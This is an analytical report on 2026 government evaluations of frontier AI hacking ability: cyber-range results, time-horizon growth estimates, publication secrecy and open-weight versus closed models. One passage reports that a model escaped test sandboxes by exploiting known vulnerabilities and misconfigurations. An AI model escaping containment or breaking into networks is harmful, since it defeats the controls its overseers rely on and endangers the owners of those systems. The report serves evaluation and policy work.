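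AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $85 a run, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would cost about $283 per takeover. This is only an illustration, because neither Opus model finished the range and Mythos Preview may cost considerably more to run. Still, $283 is much less than a security expert would charge for 20 hours of work.

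### From the range to a real network

The institute limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" because of how the range was designed.

"Weakly defended" means that the range had no defenders or alarms. An attempt that uses tens of millions of tokens can include many commands, and in a company with good monitoring, a few conspicuous ones might expose the attacker. The model had no reason to be quiet in the range, so whether a run was noisy or discreet is not good evidence of how quietly the model could work under surveillance.

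"Vulnerable" here means that the network had a way through. UK AISI and CAISI list this intentional attack path as one way The Last Ones differs from real environments. As with the puzzles, there is always something to find, whereas a real network may have no usable route, or several that nobody planned. The difference matters less for a company that installs updates late and lets staff reuse passwords, because an intruder may well find a route much like the planted one. Success in the range is much weaker evidence that a model could break into a well-maintained company.

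In the same period, outside testers also tried the early snapshot of Mythos Preview on sandboxes, sealed-off environments meant to contain a program. According to Anthropic, it was very good at escaping through known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes. In a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured and recently patched sandbox. This was a single evaluation of a weaker checkpoint, so it doesn't show that patched systems are safe. But it fits the view that the success on The Last Ones was due in good part to weaknesses the designers had put there.

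In July 2026, however, AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform. They found and fixed several real issues that nobody had planted, so recent models can evidently help to find weaknesses in a working organisation's systems. But this was a defensive exercise in which engineers and security staff worked alongside the models, and finding mistakes with the owner's help is much easier than breaking into a system the owner is defending.

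AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and that it would build hardened ranges with monitoring and incident response. By May, it was developing new ranges and adding active defences. In April it also gave the conventional advice to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs.

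### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic had called Mythos Preview a leap in hacking ability, and some security specialists dismissed the announcement as marketing. In June, Epoch AI tried to settle the dispute by collecting all the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of hacking ability. It then drew a straight trend line through the scores of models since early 2025 to estimate how many months ahead of the trend a new model was.

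Epoch AI estimated that the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both intervals are entirely above zero, so both models probably beat the trend. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

The reviewers gave two reasons why others had seen little difference. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint, which was very close to it. Others had relied on nearly saturated benchmarks, on which the best models scored close to the maximum. In Anthropic's own testing, for example, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles it attempted on each of ten tries, a result no later model can improve on.

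Epoch AI's finding depends partly on the British government's tests. Its index includes the institute's cyber ranges and its puzzle scores, with each of the four difficulty levels counted as a separate benchmark. Epoch AI also lists the ranges among the benchmarks that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead. The review therefore does not separately confirm the range result, but it is useful because it sets The Last Ones beside other benchmarks on which the model also did much better than its predecessors.

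The review mainly distinguished finding software flaws from developing exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear advance in developing exploits, but its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

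The Last Ones can't settle this part of the argument. The simulated network's security flaws are mostly of familiar kinds, and the difficulty is finding a route through the network and following it to the end. Anthropic restricted access to the model largely because it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, which is a different skill.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security specialist who has worked in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), divides the evidence in much the same way. In general hacking, including attacks on networks, the essay rates Mythos Preview as probably not much better than GPT-5.5, which is cheaper to run. Mythos Preview's lead was in exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome on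 16 to 18 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told viewers in April that Mythos was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he would no longer make that claim and was "50/50" on whether the model's abilities had been overstated. He described the British institute's analysis as broadly consistent with Anthropic's claims but more measured, especially about hardened systems.

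Wiblin also argued that the size of Mythos Preview's lead mattered less than what models could now do. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, he wrote, that was more concerning, because it meant the ability was spreading faster. Later range results support his point about speed. According to UK AISI / CAISI, four publicly released models whose developers keep the parameters private had finished The Last Ones by July, and the most reliable did so in 7 of 10 attempts.

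## Estimating how fast the capability grows, November 2025 to May 2026

A government needs to know how fast models are improving to decide how soon to prepare for takeovers like those of spring 2026. To measure this, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of hacking task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) introduced the method for software tasks in March 2025, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains it in detail.

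A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How the measure works

AISI first assigns each of its hacking puzzles the time a human expert would need to solve it. For over a third of the puzzles, it measured this by timing experts. For the rest, experts estimated the time, and their estimates could be too high or too low.

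A model then attempts the puzzles with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its success rate usually falls as the human time rises, and the testers fit a curve to the decline. In the standard version, the chance $p$ of solving a puzzle that takes a human $h$ minutes is

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 h)}}$$

where $a$ reflects the model's general ability and $b$ sets how steeply success falls each time the human time doubles. The 80% time horizon is the length at which this curve passes through 80%. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, because a model succeeds more often on shorter tasks.

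AISI estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to those in AISI's suite. Sonnet 4.5 was not the most capable model at hacking at the time, so the example illustrates the unit of measurement rather than the best result.

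The 80% success rate is an average over puzzles. METR found that on software tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore solve a given 16-minute puzzle every time or never.

To get a growth rate, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

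$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

Here $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is the time since then in months, and $D$ is the doubling time.

### From 8 months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months at 80% success. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of $2^{12/8}$, or about 2.8, at the slower rate and $2^{12/4.7}$, or about 5.9, at the faster one. A 16-minute horizon would therefore reach about 45 minutes or 94 minutes. Over two years, the growth would be 8-fold or about 34-fold.

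The two estimates cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. The 4.7 months applies to models since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The AI Security Institute based its earlier chart on models going back to early 2023, when the horizon at 50% success was under ten minutes. By mid-2025 it was over an hour. If growth sped up in late 2024, the longer period would give a slower average even if the pace didn't change between November and February. The institute also called the 8 months an upper bound, which allowed for a faster pace.

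The same thing happens with software tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These figures are good evidence that growth has accelerated, but they indicate that much of the acceleration happened in 2024 or earlier.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both British trends. In May, AISI wrote that it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

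In April 2026 a simpler version of the estimate reached the public through *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, in which two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, urged companies to treat cybersecurity as an essential part of running a business. According to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*, the ministers wrote that the models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months before. Doubling every 4 months means 8-fold growth in a year, more than the 5.9-fold growth implied by the February estimate. The doubling refers to the length of the tasks models can do, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

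### Why the cap is so low

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap to compare models from different years under the same conditions. The cap also keeps scores from approaching 100%. In May, AISI said that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate time horizons.

The cost is that the horizons come out too short, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared human times with the fewest tokens any model had needed on 78 of its own puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens $T$ rose roughly as a power of the human time:

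$$T \propto h^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

Doubling the human time therefore raises the tokens needed by about 60% to 100%. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions, so a limit of 2.5 million tokens starts to cut models off on tasks of around an hour. Individual tasks vary a lot around this average, and the strongest models have solved much longer puzzles within the limit.

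A real attacker would not face such a tight limit. When AISI raised its own limit to 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 of the institute's puzzles. At 50 million tokens, all ten models' scores were still rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in token budget. The newer models solved harder puzzles, solved them more consistently, and needed fewer tokens for the puzzles they could solve.

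This last finding complicates the case for a fixed token cap. If a new model solves the same puzzles as an old one with half the tokens, it will finish more of them before the cap and get a longer horizon, even though the old model could solve them all with more tokens. Growth measured under the cap therefore reflects both greater skill and lower token use. Both matter to an attacker who pays by the token, but only greater skill makes new kinds of attack possible.

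### Where the puzzles run out

The longest puzzle in the suite takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap, and solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the cap.

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, the model has to start failing somewhere in the range of lengths tested. When a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, very different curves fit the results about equally well, which is why the upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are large.

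Six puzzles are also too few to confirm a high success rate. A model that can solve only 61% of 8-to-12-hour puzzles would still solve every puzzle in a random set of six about one time in twenty. The testers could not establish from those six puzzles alone that even Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon above 8 hours.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because AISI has only a few timings for the six longest puzzles. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 software tasks of 8 hours or more. Collecting more timings is expensive, because timing several experts on a 12-hour task takes days of skilled work.

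Some errors in the human times do not affect the growth rate. If every time in the suite were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. But experts may misjudge long tasks by a different factor than short ones, which would change the doubling time. If they overestimate long tasks so that true time grows only as the 0.8 power of estimated time, a measured doubling time of 4.7 months would correspond to a true one of about 5.9 months (4.7 / 0.8). If they underestimate long tasks, the true doubling time would be shorter than measured.

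The security company Armadin had also judged public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025, co-founder David Slater told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if the old tests look inadequate, but the British results show a similar pattern even on private puzzles.

Adding the simulated networks would extend the scale to longer tasks, since one of them, The Last Ones, takes an expert about 20 hours. AISI leaves them out of its horizon estimates because it had only two in May.

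### How far other estimates agree

With so few leading models, one unusual result could skew the trend. AISI checked for this by removing each model in turn and fitting the curve again. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of about 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold per year. Even the slowest rate is nearly twice the yearly growth implied by the November estimate. The check rules out dependence on a single model, but it can't detect errors in the puzzles, which affect every model in the fit.

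AISI also calculated from METR's results on software tasks that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. These figures are close to the 4.7 months estimated from AISI's own cyber tasks, so the rapid growth is unlikely to be peculiar to those tasks.

The two trends are weaker support than two fully independent measurements would be, because both groups use the same method and test many of the same companies' models, and METR includes some cybersecurity tasks in its suite. Both also use self-contained tasks that a program can score. If models are improving faster on such tasks than on messier work, both trends would overstate the rate of growth for the same reason.

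How closely the estimates agree also depends on the choice of models and tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR attributed the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

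Outside government, three groups have measured time horizons for hacking. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, tested models from the previous five years on five hacking benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months.

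| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | Early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Peters | Hacking | 50% | About 2020 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
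| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimates for recent years all have the horizon doubling within six months, which is fairly strong evidence that it doubles in months rather than years. They do not show whether it grows fourfold or seventeenfold a year.

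The groups agree much less about the horizons themselves. In July 2025, Peters found that the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks estimated to take experts 6 minutes. A few months earlier, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) had put the horizon at about an hour, based on the time a median competitor needed. Its data came from the AI track of a hacking competition with 8,129 registered human teams. The puzzles and the AI teams' setups also differed. A "one-hour horizon" therefore means little unless the reader knows whose time it refers to and on which tasks.

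### What a doubling means

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, because a task's difficulty for AI may not rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, and let the relation between difficulty and human time take whatever shape fitted best.

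Difficulty barely increased with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The study did not test hacking puzzles, but if they follow the same pattern, a model with a 16-minute horizon was in the flat range, and some of the fast growth in 2025 came from crossing that range. In that case, growth at the same rate beyond 30 minutes would require models to improve faster than before.

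A simple model shows how a steady improvement can produce exponential growth in the horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as $n$ independent steps, each with a small chance $\epsilon$ of a fatal error. The chance of finishing is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $q$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\epsilon}$$

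A model that errs on 1% of steps can complete a task of about 22 steps with 80% success, and one that errs on 0.5% can complete a task of about 44. Raising reliability per step by only half a percentage point, from 99% to 99.5%, therefore doubles the 80% horizon. Under this error model, the 50% horizon is always about three times the 80% horizon, so both double at the same rate, as the institute found in November 2025.

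The formula simplifies real hacking, where a model can often recover from an error, but a single step it does not know how to do will stop it, however reliable it is on other steps. Still, the formula helps explain why a modest improvement on individual steps can turn a model that rarely finishes a long task into one that often does.

### The estimate of mid-2026

In mid-2026, AISI measured the trend again, this time at two token budgets and for models released over the past year. The trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the lower budget and 40 to 50 days at the higher one.

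Even at the old cap, this is far faster than February's estimate of 4.7 months (about 143 days). It suggests that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were more than an isolated jump, although one year of leading models is short enough for a few strong releases to dominate.

The token budget changes the estimated horizons even more than it changes the trend. For the strongest models, AISI estimated horizons of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The 2-hour estimate looks low given GPT-5.5's near-perfect record on the longest puzzles under the same cap. A fitted curve can produce such a low estimate if a model sometimes fails on much shorter puzzles, because the curve has to fall steadily as tasks get longer. AISI has noted that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

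The 14-hour estimate is longer than the suite's longest puzzle in May, which was 12 hours. Unless AISI added longer puzzles before making this estimate, it had to extend the curve beyond its data. If the figure kept doubling every 50 days, it would grow about 160-fold in a year, from 14 hours to more than 2,200, which is over a year of full-time human work. AISI had already cautioned in May that its fitted curve was not a prediction. To find out whether growth continues near this rate, it would need tasks many times longer than its current ones, with reliable human times for each.

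## What the agencies publish and what they keep back, 2024 to 2026

The agencies run more tests than they report, and every estimate of how fast models are improving depends on scores that an agency or a developer chose to publish. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to The Decoder, but its published reports cover only a handful of models.

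### How a result reaches the public

The agencies publish the fullest accounts of their tests. CAISI (2026) summarised its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a few bullet points and a chart on a web page, and described its methods in a separate 21-page report. AISI mostly publishes blog posts, sometimes with a longer paper. The two agencies also issue joint statements, such as their note of 23 July 2026 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published a week after the model's release.

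Other findings appear in a developer's system card. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, for example, described how outside testers had tested the model on sealed-off environments. Readers get such findings in the developer's words and can't tell what the developer left out.

The agencies never publish some results, though published texts occasionally hint at them. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes AISI describing a July 2026 post as its "first public analysis" of the gap between open-weight and closed models. The word "public" suggests that AISI may have done earlier analyses for readers inside government.

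### One report and one joint note

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is one of the most detailed American reports. The joint UK AISI and CAISI note on Kimi K3 is shorter and includes a result from The Last Ones.

| | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact compressed version, chips and settings | Name and release date |
| Safeguards in capability tests | System-level off for the American models; model-level on for all | System-level off for the American models |
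| Scaffold | Named and publicly available | Not named |
| Budget | 1 million weighted tokens for puzzles; 300 messages per exploit task | 100 million tokens per attempt on the range |
| Attempts per task | Not given | 10 on the range |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors | 95% intervals for exploit scores; none for range averages |
| Hacking tasks | Two public benchmarks | One public benchmark, one private range |
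| Transcripts | None | None |

In the entry on safeguards, "system-level" refers to the programs that monitor conversations, and "model-level" refers to the refusals trained into the model. CAISI had the monitoring switched off for the American models but left the refusals in place, so an occasional refusal could still have lowered a score.

CAISI and AISI count tokens differently, so CAISI's much smaller token budget can't be compared directly with AISI's. CAISI counts output in full, new input at 23%, and all input, including text the model rereads, at 2%. A model that rereads its record at every step could take in up to nearly 50 million tokens before using up a budget of 1 million. Readers can work this out only because CAISI published the percentages.

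CAISI does not give the number of attempts, but the standard errors contain a clue. If a model solves a share $p$ of 285 puzzles and each puzzle counts once, as a pass or a fail, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{285}}$$

For GLM-5.2, which solved 39.3% of the puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, the formula gives an error of 2.9 percentage points. This matches the figure CAISI published, and the formula also reproduces CAISI's error figures for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each puzzle therefore seems to have counted once, though a pass could mean success in a single try or in one of several tries.

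On ExploitBench, a model can earn up to 16 marks for each of the 41 flaws. CAISI's error bars for this test are consistent with three attempts per flaw, with every mark treated as an independent observation. The marks are probably not independent, because a model that reaches a late stage of an exploit has usually passed the earlier ones. If CAISI did calculate the error bars this way, they are too small. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9, in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint note six days later. Wider error bars would make that difference less surprising, but neither publication explains it.

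In the joint note, the agencies call the results preliminary and warn that Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They also repeat the usual caveats about The Last Ones.

The note is much less informative about the American models. The agencies write that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5 steps on average, without naming those models or saying how many there were. They also give only averages, not the step at which each model's ten attempts ended. Those results would have shown how much the runs varied without revealing anything about the route through the network. The page is marked as updated on 12 August, but the agencies do not explain what changed.

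Neither publication gives a reason for withholding transcripts or the design of the range. NIST has explained a similar choice for an image analysis programme, where it keeps test data sealed off so that the data cannot leak into models' training, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The same worry applies to a private range. Transcripts of successful attacks carry an extra risk, since a reader could use them as instructions.

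### The terms of access

Testing a closed model before its release depends on the developer's cooperation. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to such testing in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five.

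The new agreements cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). They also allow the government to test in classified settings. NIST later removed its announcement without explanation, according to CIO Dive, but the removal does not by itself cancel the agreements.

CAISI needs no such agreement to test an open-weight model. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own servers, so it owed Z.ai no confidentiality. That, along with CAISI's remit to assess rival countries' systems, probably helps explain why so many of its full reports are about Chinese models.

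Little is publicly known about whether developers can review an agency's findings before publication, or whether they can correct errors, delay a report or veto it. If an agency publishes no embarrassing results about a partner company, readers cannot tell whether the testers found none or the company objected until those terms are public.

### The executive order of June 2026

Mythos Preview's hacking ability pushed the White House towards a larger role in testing. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have let the government review models for up to 90 days, but he backed out after technology executives and some of his advisers objected to the length of the reviews. On 2 June he signed a version that limited them to 30 days.

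The White House published the text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA is the main American signals intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. The three must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and others. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

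A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together for early access. Because the partners get the model before the public, officials could see it well over a month before public release, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A developer could also give the testers much less time. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

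The text of the order does not transfer CAISI's work to the three other bodies. It does not name CAISI or require it to end its evaluations or agreements. The order classifies the new benchmarking process, but not all government test results, and officials may share assessments from that process with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

But on 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

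On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). CAISI released the GLM-5.2 report three weeks later, so any pause on reports about Chinese models was short.

The three bodies also had to design the voluntary framework by which companies submit models. A White House official said it was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is not classified, but the official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 10 September it was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models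 remains hidden* (2026).

The reviews may be less voluntary in practice than on paper, because companies have seen the government restrict access to models and so have good reason to volunteer. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market through export controls until the company had strengthened their security. According to Semafor, the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its next model to government-approved users.

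### How matters stood in December 2026

By December the United States had two overlapping systems for testing. The centre, now called CAISSI, was still responsible for leading unclassified evaluations. Since the summer it had published assessments of GLM-5.2, its successor GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3. ABC News had reported that the centre's staff now answered to the White House, which could give officials there a more direct say over what it publishes.

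The NSA was taking a key role in the classified programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The public knows who decides whether a model is covered, but not the test, the threshold or the participants. The evidence suggests that a new classified programme is running alongside the centre's work, but it doesn't show that the centre has handed over all its testing.

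### What selective publication does to the evidence

Since July 2026, CAISI's public reports have all been about Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview are in an appendix to the GLM-5.2 report. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. CAISI chose which American models to include, so the highest score in the report may not be the highest the government has measured.

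Agencies also choose when to publish. The GLM-5.2 report appeared 31 days after the model's release, and results for an unreleased model may stay private for much longer. If no agency has reported a capability, models may lack it, or an agency may not have published the result yet. A published success shows that a capability existed by the publication date, but it may have existed earlier.

Selection can also make lucky results look typical. Suppose that an agency gave ten equally capable models ten attempts each at a range, and every model had a true completion rate of 30%. The chance that any one of them would complete at least six runs is

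$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k}\approx 0.047$$

The chance that at least one of the ten would do so is $1-(1-0.047)^{10}$, or about 38%. If the agency published only the best score, readers would have that same chance of seeing a rate at least twice the true one. Nothing indicates that AISI or CAISI chooses results this way, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing how many models the agencies tested. A list of completed evaluations, even without scores, would help them check.

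Outsiders can check only some of these results by repeating the tests. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, because the model and both benchmarks are public. Repeating the comparison with the American models requires versions without system-level safeguards, which the companies do not offer to the public. The result on The Last Ones, which most resembles a real intrusion, is the hardest to check because outsiders cannot repeat that test with any model without AISI's permission.

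A joint statement by two governments is somewhat reassuring, but it is a replication only if each government runs the same test separately. The Kimi K3 note gives a single set of results. For GLM-5.2, CAISI checked its setup by reproducing scores that Z.ai had published on a science test and a mathematics test. This is good evidence that CAISI was running the model properly, but it doesn't verify the hacking scores.

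### Secrecy and disclosure

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks, because published puzzles can end up in training data and the agency then has to build replacements. Developers are also more likely to hand over unreleased models if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets. If the threshold were public, a company would know how well its model could do before the NSA counted it as covered, and might be tempted to hold the model just below that level during testing.

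Even Budd, who favored publication, agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal the technology. He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

Critics of the American programme worry most about unchecked power. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says classification may allow the government to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. Smaller AI companies complain that while the rules stay private, officials may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start (Nolan, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. In September, the group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies amid allegations that the secrecy could hide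 corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

Another objection is scientific. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, and no outside body checks for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The process would take longer and cost more, but independent experts could look for errors without the tests being made public.

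Software may also solve part of the problem. CAISI is working with OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, on ways to evaluate a model while protecting the developer's secrets and the test data. If such methods prove practical for hacking tests, an outside group could run a private benchmark without receiving a copy of it.

The agencies have good reason to withhold the tasks, the transcripts and the layout of a cyber range. They have much less reason to withhold the number of attempts, the token budget, the safeguard settings and the spread of results, because none of these would help an attacker. CAISI published most of them for GLM-5.2 without any apparent harm. Keeping the unclassified framework secret is harder to justify, because it describes how companies and officials should deal with each other, not how to break into anything.

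## Comparing open-weight and closed models, May to August 2026

CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models are best known for reporting how many months a model trails the American frontier. Governments want that figure because an open release cannot be undone. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor and ban users, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can keep a copy, remove the trained refusals and run it without monitoring.

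AISI therefore treats the gap between open-weight and closed models as preparation time. While only closed models have a given hacking skill, defenders with access to them have a chance to find and repair weaknesses. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use the same skill without the closed models' safeguards. AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models, such as private hosting and some kinds of safety research, and says it aims to balance these against the risk.

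### How testers count the months

The simplest way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones is to find a leading closed model that scored about as well on the same tasks and compare their release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, did about as well on AISI's puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind on those puzzles.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is smallest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a month each month until a better open model appears. It also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July but planned to publish the parameters by 27 July, and users could not remove its safeguards until the parameters were published.

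### One score from many tests

CAISI first combines many tests into one score for each model, using an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, the chance $p$ that the model solves the task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

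CAISI estimates every $\theta$ and $\delta$ together from the record of which models solved which tasks. It then reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 more points multiply the odds of solving any task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a lead of $\Delta$ points changes them as follows:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = 10^{\Delta/400}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

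A model that solves a task half the time has 1 to 1 odds of success. Another 400 points would raise its odds to 10 to 1, a success rate of 10/11, or about 91%. The same 400 points would raise a model's success rate from 10% to 53% on a harder task, or from 91% to 99% on an easier one.

The method puts models on one scale even if they were not all given the same tests. It can also estimate missing scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on only some of the 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the method to infer a score of 32% for the full set.

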